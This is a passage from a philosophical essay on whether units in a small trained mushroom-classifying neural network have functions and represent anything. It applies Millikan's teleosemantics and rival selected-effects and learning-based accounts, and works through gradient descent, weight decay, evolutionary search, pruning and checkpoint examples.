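The training program has the function of producing networks that fit their examples by design, because somebody wrote it to do that. It may also have this function directly, as a screwdriver does, if programmers copied it because earlier copies produced good networks while rival methods did worse. This history is plausible, since programmers often reuse code that has worked before, but it is undocumented. Even if it is false, the program still has its function by design.

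*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts teleosemantics to AI systems, notes that the functions in such theories are typically biological. Code has no genes, but a screwdriver has none either and still has a function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) reports that several philosophers now explain what AI systems represent by appealing to functions that come from the history of "a system or lineage of systems", though the paper argues for an alternative. A lineage could matter here because the mushroom network has only a short history, while the code that trained it may have a long one.

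Like an adding machine, the program has a relational function. It is supposed to produce weights that fit whatever examples it receives. The set of examples is the adaptor, and the product varies with it. For example, in a second forest, a mushroom might be poisonous only if it is both red and spotted. The answers below are in the order neither mark, spotted only, red only, both marks.

| | Poisonous with exactly one mark | Poisonous with both marks |
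|---|---|---|
| Relational function of the program | produce weights that fit the examples | produce weights that fit the examples |
| Adaptor | examples with the answers 0, 1, 1, 0 | examples with the answers 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Adapted function of the program | produce weights that give 0, 1, 1, 0 | produce weights that give 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Adapted device | these trained weights, with −2 from h2 to the output | these trained weights, with 1 from h2 to the output and 0 from h1 |
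| Derived function of the weights | flag mushrooms with exactly one mark | flag mushrooms with both marks |

h2 is active for the same mushrooms in both forests, but it cancels a false alarm in one and raises the alarm in the other. The examples themselves get no function from the program. Millikan makes this point about the bees' nectar, which the dance has to match but the dancing bee did not make.

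The trained weights have their function as soon as the program finishes, even if no program has received examples from this forest before. On Roloff's account, a person's first concept of democracy also has its function from the start.

### How specific is h2's function?

People who accept all this about the trained weights as a whole could still disagree about h2's function. It may have no function of its own, or only the general one of helping the network flag mushrooms correctly. Or it may have the specific function of being active when a mushroom is red and spotted, and so lowering the output by two.

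On one view, a unit that cancels has no proper function and merely functions as a canceller, as clouds function as rain producers. The training program's job is to produce weights that fit the examples, and a single unit's weights do not fit anything on their own. Millikan says that a chameleon's brown skin does not have a function "all by itself", because only the whole relation between skin and background has one.

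However, she then gives the skin a derived function. She says a product's derived functions are what its adapted features must do for the whole relational structure to perform its further functions. The chameleon's skin is brown, and that color must hide the animal on this bark. Similarly, h2 subtracts two when both marks are present, and it must do so for this network to treat red spotted mushrooms as harmless. h2 can have a derived function even though it works only together with h1, since brown skin hides a chameleon only together with brown bark.

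The view that h2 has only the general function has a better argument behind it. On brown bark the skin has to be brown, but the mushroom examples do not require any unit that is active for both marks. Here is another network that gives all the right answers:

- a = max(0, x1 − x2)
- b = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = a + b

In this network, a is active only for plain red mushrooms, and b only for spotted mushrooms that are not red. Both are inactive for a red spotted mushroom, so there is nothing to cancel. A program that produced these weights would have performed its function just as well. If the set of examples is the only adaptor, then the program's adapted function is to produce the correct flags, and the role of h2 is just how one run happened to do that.

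*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* proposes that a weight configuration's function depends on its role in minimizing the loss. This leaves the question open, because it could mean that every configuration has the same function, to reduce the loss, or that each has the function of doing whatever it specifically does to reduce the loss.

The best reply in defense of the specific function is that the program fits each weight to the rest of the network as well as to the examples. It works in steps, and at each step the slope for a weight depends on the current values of all the other weights. When the outgoing weight of h2 was still −1, h1 was already contributing 2 for a red spotted mushroom, so with the other weights fixed, the only way to improve was to make h2's weight more negative. For that step, the adaptor was the examples together with the rest of the network.

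Suppose a beaver packs mud wherever it hears water escaping from its dam. The mud it packs into a particular leak is for stopping that leak, even though no beaver has met that leak before and it exists only because of how the sticks happen to lie. Similarly, the change to h2 is for correcting the error on red spotted mushrooms, even though that error depended on the values the other weights happened to have.

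We can check this against Roloff's three conditions by treating the update rule, the part of the program that changes the weights, as the producer and h2's new outgoing weight as the product:

1. Given the examples and the other weights, the rule has the adapted functions of making this weight more negative (F1) and of lowering the output for red spotted mushrooms (F2).
2. The rule lowers the output by first changing the weight.
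3. The rule changed the weight in the normal way, by following the slope of the loss.

The new weight then has the derived function of lowering the output for red spotted mushrooms. If earlier steps fitted h2's incoming weights in the same way, so that h2 became active for these mushrooms, then h2 as a whole has the specific function.

A critic could still reject the first condition by saying that only the whole program has a function, not the update rule inside it. But such programs produce good weights because the rule reduces the errors that remain at each step. If Millikan is right that the parts of an evolved adding mechanism have functions that match their contributions, it is hard to see why the update rule should be different. The same reasoning applies whether people copied the program for its results or a programmer wrote the rule for exactly this job.

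Looking at the training steps can also show which of two units is for correcting the other, which we can't tell from the finished weights alone. For a red spotted mushroom, h1 adds two and h2 subtracts two, and each has to do so given what the other does. In the step described above, h1 stayed the same and training changed h2 to suit it, so h2 is for correcting h1. In ordinary training, though, all the weights usually change at once, and the units come to suit one another. Millikan notes that traits often evolve together in this way. In that case, each unit may have a function that we can state only by mentioning the other.

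### A function, or just a way of performing one?

Even if training shaped h2 for its specific role, that role might be too specific to be its function. Millikan says that one of her heart's functions is to help her wiggle her toes, but only because the heart supplies all her organs with what they need to do their jobs. Similarly, a dog's mouth is for carrying things. If the dog learns to fetch the newspaper, carrying newspapers becomes an adapted function of its mouth, not a separate function from carrying. One might say that cancelling the double count for red spotted mushrooms is to h2 what toe-wiggling is to the heart, and that h2 is really for helping to flag correctly.

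The comparison fails because the heart supplies the toes in exactly the same way as it supplies the liver. "Supplying the organs" therefore describes the heart's work very generally but still explains how the heart does it. "Helping to flag correctly" does not explain how h2 works, and it is equally true of h1, which helps by raising the output, whereas h2 helps by lowering it. Giving both units only this function would be like saying that hearts and lungs are both for keeping the animal alive, which is true but leaves out what each does first to achieve that.

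The general and specific functions are therefore compatible. h2 lowers the output for red spotted mushrooms, which keeps the network from giving a false alarm, which may in turn keep someone from throwing away a good mushroom. These functions form a series, like those of the heart. Millikan remarks that finding out all the functions of a system's parts is the same as finding out how the system works. So the cancelling is both a function of h2 and the way the network performs its own function.

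The demand for generality does rule out descriptions that are too detailed. Suppose the examples included 40 photographs of red spotted mushrooms, and the camera turned all of them into the same pair of ones. It would be silly to give h2 a separate function for each photograph. Its function also covers red spotted mushrooms that were not in the photographs. Millikan says that the canals in our inner ears are for keeping us upright in a gravitational field, not just one as strong as the Earth's, so an astronaut on the moon still uses them for their purpose.

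But generality has limits too. If the camera reported a pinkish mushroom with faint spots as x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.7, then h1 would be 1.5, h2 would be 0.5 and the output would be 0.5. The formulas still apply, but it is doubtful that h2 would be performing its function. The astronaut's canals produce the same benefit on the moon by the same process, whereas nothing in h2's history determines whether a mushroom like this one ought to raise the alarm.

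On the training route, then, the specific function has the best case, if we accept that the update rule has a relational function whose adaptor includes the other weights. Otherwise, only the general function is left. Even if we accept this, a network with millions of weights may not have many units like h2, because a single training step changes a great many weights at once to reduce the errors on a mixed batch of examples. A specific function might then belong to a group of weights, or to a feature spread over many units, without belonging to any single unit.

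### The idle unit

h3 is a useful test, because a theory that gave it the same function as h2 would make functions far too easy to get. The same program gave it its weights, but only by drawing them at random at the start, and no later step fitted it to anything. There is nothing it has to do for the network to flag correctly. So it does not have the specific function of cancelling the double count, or any other specific function, and coming out of a training program is not enough to give a unit one.

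Products that come out wrong, such as false beliefs, still have functions, but h3 went through less of its normal process than they usually do. A mechanism that forms a false belief has usually gone through most of its normal steps. A training program normally makes a useful unit by drawing random weights and then adjusting them, and h3 went through only the first stage. The definition requires only a rough fit with the normal explanation, so a lenient reading could still give h3 a function. Even then, we could not say which specific thing h3 was supposed to do, because no error ever led to a change in it.

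A more modest and more convincing claim is that h3 may have the function of being available for training to shape, and fails to perform it because it is silent. Programs start with random weights so that training has a variety of units to work on, some of which will turn out more useful than others. Similarly, a plant scatters many seeds, most of which fall on infertile ground. Being available for training to shape is as general a function as the one h3 gets from the designer.

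Training can also make a unit silent. Suppose the third unit had started as max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.5), with an outgoing weight of −2, while h1 and h2 already had their final weights. For a red spotted mushroom, this unit would equal 0.5 and lower the output to −1, when it should be 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the unit's bias would be 1. With a step size of 1.5 and everything else held fixed, the bias would go from −1.5 to −3. The unit would then be an exact duplicate of h3, but in this case training would have made it silent because it was causing an error.

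The bias of −3 now has a derived function, which is to keep the unit quiet. If someone stuffs a cloth into a doorbell because it rings at night, the cloth is for keeping the bell quiet, but this doesn't mean that the bell is for being quiet. In the same way, the unit itself need not have gained a specific function. Together with the h2 that a memory fault damaged, which also ended up with a bias of −3, we now have three units that compute the same thing:

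| Unit | How its bias came to be −3 | Function from the designer | Function from the training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| damaged h2 | training set it to −1, then a fault changed it | help to flag correctly | cancel the double count, which it can no longer do |
| h3 | the program drew it at random and never changed it | help to flag correctly | none |
| silenced unit | training lowered it from −1.5 | help to flag correctly | its bias is for keeping it quiet |

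The units' different histories support the thought that h2 is broken while h3 is merely idle, because only h2 has lost the ability to do something specific that it was for. If we consider only what the designer wanted from hidden units in general, we can't distinguish them, because all three were supposed to help and none does.

Capraru proposes that the historical theory include a condition about contributing to a goal, partly to stop it from assigning too many functions. If we required a unit to have contributed to correct flags at some time, h3 would not even have the general function, while the damaged h2 would keep both its functions. This would fit the intuition that h3 isn't for anything. But it would also mean that the unused socket behind the fridge is not for supplying power, unless we counted what other sockets have done.

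The opposite of h3 would be a unit that training never changed but that does something useful. Suppose the random draw gave every weight in the mushroom network its correct value. The loss and every slope would then be zero from the start, so the program would change nothing. The h2 in this network would cancel the double count as well as the trained h2 does. But no step would have fitted it to that role, so on the producer route it would have only the general function, and its cancelling would be a lucky accident. We could attribute the specific function to it only by saying that training can give weights functions by keeping them as well as by changing them, which would mean treating training as a process of selection.

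## Is training a selection process that gives units functions of their own?

The lucky network is the one that got all its weights right by chance. If the function of its unit h2 is to cancel the double count, that must be because training kept h2 for cancelling it, much as natural selection keeps a trait for what it does. On this view, ordinary units would also have functions of their own, regardless of what anyone wrote the training program to do.

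### What happens in one step

Suppose again that h2's outgoing weight is −1 and that everything else in the network has its final value. For a red spotted mushroom, which is harmless, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. For simplicity, let the loss be half the squared error on this one mushroom. The loss is then 0.5, and its slope with respect to the weight is the error times h2's activation, or 1 × 1 = 1. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves to −1.5. The output for the same mushroom falls to 0.5, and the loss to 0.125. Two more steps take the weight to −1.75 and then −1.875, halving the distance to −2 each time.

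The new weight depends on the old one, as a copy in Millikan's sense must. If the old weight had been −0.8, the same step would have produced −1.4. So we could call the new weight a rough copy of the old, but copies in this sense are very common. The earth's position has no function, yet Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, quotes Millikan's remark that the earth's position and velocity reproduce themselves every year, since they would be different now if they had been different a year ago.

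Millikan's requirement of competition excludes such cases. The ancestors must have had some character that correlated with the effect across a set of things, some of which lacked that character, and the correlation must have held because the character caused the effect. A heart meets this requirement because there were once animals with differently built hearts that pumped less well.

In our step, there were no such rivals, because gradient descent used calculus to work out the direction from the one existing weight. If the program had instead tried weights of −0.9 and −1.1, found losses of 0.605 and 0.405, and kept −1.1, that would have been a small competition between variants.

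The program changed the weight to −1.5 because a weight of −1 had let a false alarm through, not because −1.5 had worked before. No weight in this network had ever had that value. Similarly, a cook who adds salt to a bland soup is not selecting among soups, even if the soup gets better every time. Success starts to matter only when the weight is close to −2, because the program then leaves it largely unchanged.

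### The analogy with natural selection

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* rests its claim about weights on the analogy between training and natural selection. It argues that configurations of a language model's weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, just as traits that increase fitness are more likely to persist. The paper notes an important difference, which is that mutations are random while training moves the weights toward lower loss. It argues that this doesn't matter, because in both cases an optimization process gives us a clear idea of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

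Selection probably doesn't require variants to arise at random. If a plant breeder could cause only promising mutations, but still grew the new plants next to the old ones and kept whichever did best, the surviving traits would have been selected because of what happened after the variants arose. Gradient descent differs because it has only one variant at a time. Reducing the loss also doesn't make the program keep a configuration, since a weight of −1.5 was an improvement and the next step still replaced it.

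The appeal to a goal is too weak to fill this gap. A ball rolling into a bowl also keeps moving downhill until it settles at the bottom, and people often use this picture to explain gradient descent. If the ball gets stuck in a dent halfway down, it hasn't failed to perform any function. The training program differs from the ball because somebody wrote it to reduce losses, or copied it because it reduced them. But then the weights get their function through their producer's purpose, which the analogy with natural selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

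### Functions from lasting longer

Another way to rescue the analogy is to drop the requirement that things with functions be copies of earlier things. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. A thing can therefore have a persistence function, even without ancestors, if its effects made it last longer than its rivals.

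The main examples come from learning. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat tries both. Eating red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the one from the "blue" neuron. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving connection has the function of causing the rat to eat, because the brain kept it for having that effect.

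They deny that the connection is a copy of anything. A surviving connection may help its neuron form more connections later, but that is not reproduction. Similarly, if a woman's first child makes her so happy that she decides to have another, the first child is a cause of the second without being its parent.

Garson and Papineau argue that the connection still has a function, because the reasons for accepting the traditional theory apply here too. Natural selection explains why a trait is there, separates its function from its side effects, and allows it to malfunction. The rat's learning does the same for the connection. They see no good reason to require that a history of selection involve copies for it to give something a function.

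Even if they are right about the rat, gradient descent doesn't fit the pattern, because no unit outlasts another. Roloff quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's observation that without reproduction, differences in fitness can appear only if the population gets smaller. The rat's population shrank from two connections to one, but the mushroom network keeps all three of its hidden units however long we train it.

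Roloff argues that persistence functions explain why a certain individual is still around, whereas ordinary functions explain why a trait spread. Neither explains what we want to know about h2, which is why its outgoing weight is −2. We already know that h2 is still around because nothing ever threatened to remove it. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, makes a similar distinction with zebras. Selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but why Amadi the zebra has stripes seems to depend on what Amadi inherited and how Amadi developed. The history of a single h2 looks much more like Amadi's development than like the history of zebras.

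Weight decay, a common addition to training, changes this verdict. With it, the program also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, say by one per cent. After 500 steps, h3's outgoing weight has gone from −2 to about −0.01, because h3 is never active and no error pushes the weight back. h2's weight shrinks too, but as soon as it does, the output for red spotted mushrooms rises above 0 and the next step makes the weight more negative again. If the program sees a red spotted mushroom at every step and everything else stays fixed, the weight settles at about −1.96. h2's weight therefore lasts because of its effect on the output.

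Weight decay also helps with the lucky network. Without it, h2 and h3 both keep their weights forever, so h2 lasts no longer than h3 and has no persistence function. With weight decay, h2's outgoing weight persists because it cancels, even though it was correct from the start.

### Rocks, and what counts as a population

Garson's theory may attribute functions to too many things, because many things last longer than their neighbors. Kingsbury's example is a beach with hard and soft rocks. The soft rocks wear away, and the hard ones remain because they are hard. But resisting the waves isn't the function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned.

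The words "within a population" are meant to exclude the rocks. Garson requires that the members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, and how fast one rock on a beach erodes doesn't affect the others. Karen Neander, another defender of historical functions, suggested a pile of rocks in which the waves make the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied that in a proper population, most members affect most others. We can measure this by dividing the number of interactions by the number possible. Ten rocks in a row, each rubbing only against its neighbors, have 9 of 45 possible interactions, or 0.2.

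Critics have offered more difficult examples involving rocks. Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch one another score 1. Peter Schulte imagines a rockfall in which the rocks keep hitting each other on their way down, and Brandon Conley imagines rocks in a tumbler.

Hidden units pass Garson's test about as easily as the rocks in the tumbler. Suppose h1's outgoing weight can change along with h2's, and the step size is 0.1. Training on the red spotted mushroom then changes h1's weight from 1 to 0.8 and h2's from −1 to −1.1, so the output falls from 1 to 0.5. If only h2's weight had changed, the output would have been 0.9. The change to h1's weight removed much of the error that changes to h2's weight would otherwise have corrected. Units that are active for the same input constantly affect one another's training in this way, but without weight decay none of them lasts longer as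 a result.

Garson and Papineau have another way to exclude the beach. Natural selection is usually cumulative, with new adaptations building on old ones, whereas the waves sort the rocks only once. But Garson and Papineau hesitate to make cumulative selection a requirement. Dark peppered moths went from a small fraction of Manchester's peppered moths in the 1840s to more than 90 per cent by the 1890s, apparently through a simple change in wing color, and many people would say that the dark color is for camouflage. Gradient descent is cumulative, since each step builds on the last, but it eliminates nothing, which is the opposite of what happens to the rocks in the tumbler.

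Schulte's own suggestion is that members of a population must compete, so that one harms another's chances by improving its own. Roloff objects that predators and prey also compete in this way but belong to separate populations. Learning raises the same problem. In another of Garson's examples, a crab hurts an octopus, and the octopus's brain then weakens the connection that made it attack and leaves the one that makes it retreat. Schulte's condition would put more in the population than the two connections we naturally think of as competing. Each also competes with other structures in the brain, and even with the neurons of rival octopuses, since it will die if its own octopus starves. In a population that large, the fact that one connection caused a retreat no longer seems to explain why it is still there.

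Identifying h2's competitors would be just as hard. They might be the other two units, every weight in the network, or units in other networks that the park rejected. A correlation that holds in one of these groups may not hold in another, so h2's function would depend on which group we chose.

In a 2024 paper, Garson answers several critics, including Conley, who wants to require reproduction again and to explain learning by derived functions. Garson replies that requiring reproduction doesn't exclude absurd cases either. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and we can imagine a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings would fall in, and be duplicated, more often, but falling into gaps still wouldn't be the function of their smoothness.

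According to Garson, Bourrat (2021) raises a different objection, asking why rocks shouldn't have functions, if only uninteresting ones, and why we should define populations by interaction when biologists also use other definitions. Garson answers that a theory of functions should assign them to broadly the same things that biologists do, and biologists don't assign functions to rocks. On populations, he answers that whether things affect one another's survival is a fact about the world, whereas membership in "the wolf population of Idaho" depends on where somebody drew a border. If functions depended on such choices, Garson could not use them for purposes such as explaining mental representation without presupposing anybody's goals or interests.

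Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory allows one trait to have conflicting functions. An antibody might have evolved to attack foreign particles, and then have been selected within one person's body for attacking healthy tissue. Garson accepts this and doesn't see it as a problem for his theory. The traditional theory allows such conflicts too, because selection among individuals may favor a trait that selection among groups opposes.

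Garson concedes that Schulte's objection calls for a substantive revision of the theory. One obvious addition would be to require a population's members to be of the same type, but *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that such a condition does not deal with competition between species. The requirement would also make no difference to hidden units, which are all of one type.

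Derived functions avoid these difficulties because a product can have one without having had any rivals. Roloff points out that we can say what the product of an evolved learning mechanism is for without identifying a population of connections. Garson and Papineau admit that both theories assign the same functions in all familiar cases of learning, apart from special ones such as addiction, and that the issue may not be worth disputing. The two theories agree less often about trained networks, because plain gradient descent gives units derived functions but no persistence functions.

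### Functions acquired by learning

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea tie functions to learning in ways that depend less on whether anything reproduced. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and learning can give it this function. Roughly, an animal already has an internal state that correlates with, for example, the presence of food. When learning connects the state to a behavior because of that correlation, the state acquires the function of indicating food.

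Gradient descent does something close to what Dretske describes, and it requires neither copies nor rivals. The slope for an outgoing weight is the error times the unit's activation, summed over the examples. When h2's outgoing weight is −1, the only error is on the red spotted mushroom. Since h2 is active for that mushroom, its slope is 1. The slope for h3, which is silent, is 0. It would also be 0 for a unit that was active only for plain red mushrooms, because the network already gets those right. Gradient descent strengthens h2's connection to the output because h2 is active in exactly the case where the output is too high.

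Dretske's account fits less well if we let h2's other parameters change too. The training step that strengthens the connection would also raise h2's bias from −1 to −0.5, so h2 would become active for mushrooms with only one mark and would no longer indicate that both marks are present. In Dretske's account, the animal already has an indicator and then learns to use it, whereas a network learns its indicators and how to use them at the same time.

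Dretske's account may have a way around this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that, for Dretske, what matters is the information a state carries at the end of the learning period associated with it. Animals may never stop learning, so it can be hard to say when such a period ends. For our network it ends when the program stops and the weights become fixed. What h2 indicated halfway through training doesn't matter, as long as it indicates both marks by then. (If the park later resumes training with new photographs, there will be a second ending, and possibly a different function.)

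Shea's account starts from successful behavior. *The Concept of Representation in ML* summarizes the account as allowing functions to come from learning, design or stabilization as well as evolution, provided that a system's internal states reliably help guide its successful behavior. The paper suggests that language models could therefore represent things even though they never evolved.

This kind of stabilization occurs in h2's weight. If something knocks the weight from −2 to −1.8 while training continues, the output for a red spotted mushroom becomes 0.2, and a step of the same size as before brings the weight back to −1.9. Feedback has made the correct flags stable, and h2 reliably contributes to them. In the lucky network, feedback never had anything to correct, so it is doubtful whether it stabilized anything there.

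For networks that somebody trained on purpose, Dretske's and Shea's accounts mostly support the conclusion we draw from the program's own function, that h2 is for dealing with red spotted mushrooms. The disagreement appears when the learner has no function to pass on. Shea discusses Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imagined exact double of a human being, created accidentally by lightning. Shea grants that Swampman's states would represent nothing definite at first, but thinks they could come to represent something definite once it learned from feedback. On Roloff's reading of Millikan, nothing Swampman learned could have a derived function, any more than the accidental chameleon's brown skin could.

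### Which procedures select anything?

Gradient descent is only one way to produce a network, and some of the others involve much more real selection. Millikan doesn't discuss any of them. The last column below shows the result of applying her clause about copying to each.

| Procedure | What varies | What the procedure copies | Do units get direct functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | nothing, since there is only one network | at most, the old value of each weight | no |
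| reinforcement learning by trial and error | the network's actions | actions, if repeating them counts | no, though actions may |
| evolutionary search | whole networks, through random changes | the networks that score best | yes, from the second generation |
| pruning | the units' contributions to the output | nothing | no |
| choosing a checkpoint and deploying it | saved versions of one network | the chosen version | yes, in the copies, if the versions differed in the right way |

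Evolutionary search is the training method closest to natural selection. Suppose a program makes three copies of the mushroom network and randomly changes h2's outgoing weight to −0.7 in the first, −1.1 in the second and −1.4 in the third. For a red spotted mushroom, their outputs are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6. The program discards the first two networks and makes new copies of the third. Each new h2 has a weight of −1.4 because an ancestor with that weight came closer to cancelling the false alarm than the other two did, so cancelling is a direct proper function of each new h2. The h2 in the third network doesn't have this function, because its weight arose by chance, like a new mutation.

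Suppose the winner also happened to have an outgoing weight of −2.3 on h3, where the losers had −2. The copies inherit this weight, and among the three networks it correlated perfectly with success. But h3 always outputs zero, so the weight did not contribute to the success. Millikan's definition excludes the weight because it requires the correlation to exist partly because the character caused the effect.

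In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a network for the results of its actions and does not show it the right answers. A robot might, for example, be equally likely to keep a red spotted mushroom or throw it away. If it keeps one and gets a reward of 1, a simple version of a common rule raises its score for keeping such mushrooms from 0 to 0.5, which raises the probability of keeping the next one from 50 to about 62 per cent. This time the alternatives are real, because the robot sometimes keeps such mushrooms and sometimes throws them away.

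Kingsbury argues that anyone who calls learning a selection process has to say what reproduces. In the robot's case, it could be actions. Later acts of keeping resemble the rewarded one, and if the robot had thrown the mushroom away and been rewarded for it, it would probably have gone on throwing them away. That seems enough for copying in Millikan's loose sense, and she holds that behaviors learned by trial and error can have direct functions. But the robot's hidden units are in the same position as h2. The program changes their weights by following a gradient, where the reward determines how far and in which direction, and it doesn't make new units from old ones. So keeping the mushroom might have a direct function while the units that lead the robot to keep it have only derived ones.

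Pruning is the clearest case of persistence without copying. After training, a program deletes the parts of a network that contribute least. Removing h2 would bring back the false alarm, while removing h3 would change nothing, so the program deletes h3 and keeps h2. h2 outlasts h3 because it cancels, just as the rat's "red" connection outlasted the "blue" one because it led to food.

Whether Garson's theory gives h2 a function here may depend on the program's rule for deleting units. If the rule is to keep the two most useful units, h2 and h3 compete, because keeping one can mean deleting the other. If the rule is to delete any unit whose removal raises the loss by less than 0.1, h3 is deleted however useful h2 is, and the two don't compete any more than rocks on a beach do. Both rules keep h2 for the same reason, so it is hard to believe that h2 has a function under only one of them. This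 counts against making functions depend on interaction within a population.

Many pruning programs choose which connections to remove only by the size of their weights. The outgoing weights of h2 and h3 are both −2, so such a program would keep both connections to the output. They would survive because of the size of their weights rather than their effects on the flags, so this kind of pruning would not give h2 or h3 a function.

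Engineers also often save versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and deploy the one that does best in tests. Suppose the park saved three, in which h2's outgoing weight was −1, −1.5 and −1.75, and copied the last one onto the rangers' phones because it gave the weakest false alarms. The h2 on each phone meets Millikan's definition, since its weight comes from an ancestor that cancelled better than the rival versions. It only barely meets it, though, because the park chose only once and Roloff takes direct functions to require several rounds of selection.

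h1 had its final weights in all three versions. None of them would have flagged a single poisonous mushroom without it, but it made no difference to which one the park chose. If these are the only networks we compare, the clause about copying gives a function to the h2 on each phone and none to the h1 beside it. Hearts don't have this problem, although every human being has one, because there were once animals whose hearts were worse. For h1 to get a function in the same way, somebody must at some point have tried a network without a unit like it.

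## What would a unit's function make its activity mean?

Even if h2 is for cancelling the double count, its activity might not mean anything. A stomach is for digesting food and can fail to do so, but it doesn't represent food, and it doesn't misrepresent anything when it fails.

In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan points out that every unfulfilled purpose involves a relation to something that doesn't exist, since a stomach may be for digesting a meal that it never digests. The philosopher Franz Brentano had thought that only minds could have such relations, as when somebody believes on a dry day that it is raining. Functions can therefore help explain how a belief can be false, but something else has to make it a belief about rain. Millikan proposes that a state represents a purpose or a fact only by contrast, as one of a range of states that correspond to a range of possible purposes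 or facts. A stomach doesn't represent digestion, because it doesn't belong to a range of stomachs whose different forms correspond to different jobs.

### A producer, a consumer and a rule

On Millikan's theory, a representation always comes between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Here the producer and the consumers are whole animals, but they can also be mechanisms inside one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state of this kind is a representation if:

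- natural selection or learning has fitted the producer and the consumer to work together;
- the state belongs to a set of related states that the producer can make;
- the consumer performs its functions in the Normal way only if the states in this set correspond to conditions in the world according to a certain rule.

The content of each state is the condition that the rule assigns to it. For the beavers, the rule pairs a splash at a certain time and place with danger at that time and place. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger and wasted their energy when there was none, so this correspondence explains why diving benefited them. A splash with no danger nearby is therefore false, even if most splashes are false alarms. The words "in the Normal way" exclude luck. A beaver that dives at a false alarm might happen to escape a falling branch, but falling branches don't explain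 why beavers dive.

The meaning of a unit's activity depends heavily on how the consumer responds to it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on the same family of theories, describes monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response would help the monkey survive when that predator is near.

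Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, makes the same point with bees. Suppose a dance with one waggle stands for nectar 300 metres away, two waggles for 150 metres and three for 100, so that the distance is always 300 divided by the number of waggles. Then suppose the distances are shuffled, so that one waggle sends the other bees 75 metres and two send them 300. If the bees' ancestors had flown those distances and found nectar there often enough, the shuffled pairing would give the dances' contents. Shea concludes that the mere existence of a correspondence explains nothing, because a set of signs can always be paired with an equally large set of conditions in many ways. The consumers' responses and past successes pick out one of these pairings. The orderly rule does have the advantage of covering new cases. It would assign 50 metres to a six-waggle dance that no bee had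 ever performed, while the shuffled pairing would assign it nothing.

### The output unit as a consumer

Millikan's examples don't include hidden units, but we can try her conditions on the mushroom network. The obvious producer is h2, with its incoming weights and bias, and the obvious consumer is the output unit, whose function is to flag poisonous mushrooms and no others. There are only two representations, h2 at 1 and h2 at 0. Like a beaver's splash, each applies to what is there at the time, in this case the mushroom in front of the camera.

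A beaver's responses have a long history, whereas the output unit of a newly trained network has no ancestors. The cases that account for its weights are the training examples. If the update rule has the function of fitting each weight to the examples and to the other weights, then the Normal explanation of a correct flag can refer to how the network came to get the examples right. (For the copies on the rangers' phones, it can also refer to the tests that the original passed.)

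In those cases, whenever h2 was 1, h1 was 2 and the output unit subtracted two. The result, 0, was correct because the mushroom was harmless. We now have to find the condition that h2's value of 1 must correspond to for the subtraction to produce a correct flag.

On one interpretation of Millikan that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, only conditions specific to a state belong to its content. This excludes the phone's battery being charged, which is necessary when h2 is at 0 as well. It also explains why a frog's visual signals don't represent the oxygen in the air. The content can't be just "harmless" either. A mushroom with no marks is also harmless, but h2 is at 0 for it, and subtracting two would have given an output of −2.

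That leaves "red and spotted" and "harmless after all", where "after all" means despite its marks. There is also "lower the alarm by two", which is an instruction rather than a description. In the forest as we have described it, a mushroom has both marks exactly when it is harmless despite its marks. To separate the candidates, we need mud, a new species or a damaged weight:

| Case in which h2 is at 1 | "red and spotted" | "harmless after all" | "lower the alarm by two" |
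|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary red spotted mushroom | true | true | obeyed |
| poisonous red mushroom with flecks of mud | false | false | obeyed, and the flag is wrong |
| red spotted mushroom of a new, poisonous species | true | false | obeyed, and the flag is wrong |
| red mushroom of a new, harmless species, with flecks of mud | false | true | obeyed, and the flag is right by luck |
| ordinary red spotted mushroom, but h2's outgoing weight is now 0 | true | true | not obeyed |

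Both descriptions make the activation false for the muddy poisonous mushroom, as we wanted from a theory of meaning, whereas a simple causal theory would have made it true.

Not every activation needs to have a content, however. A pinkish mushroom with faint spots, for example, can set h2 to 0.5, and the output unit then subtracts one. No training example was like this, so nothing in the forest's past determines which condition 0.5 corresponds to. In this respect, h2's two values are more like Shea's shuffled list than his orderly rule.

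### Describing and directing at once

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive. She argues that some representations are both, and names these pushmi-pullyu representations after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

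Her simplest example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. The call can help feed them only if there is food there, so it also describes food as being there. The one call therefore has two different contents. A chick responds directly to the call by going wherever the hen has found food, presumably without first forming a belief that there is food, recalling that it wants to eat, and working out what to do.

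Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal that represents facts about its surroundings separately from its goals must be able to combine the two before it can use the facts or act on the goals.

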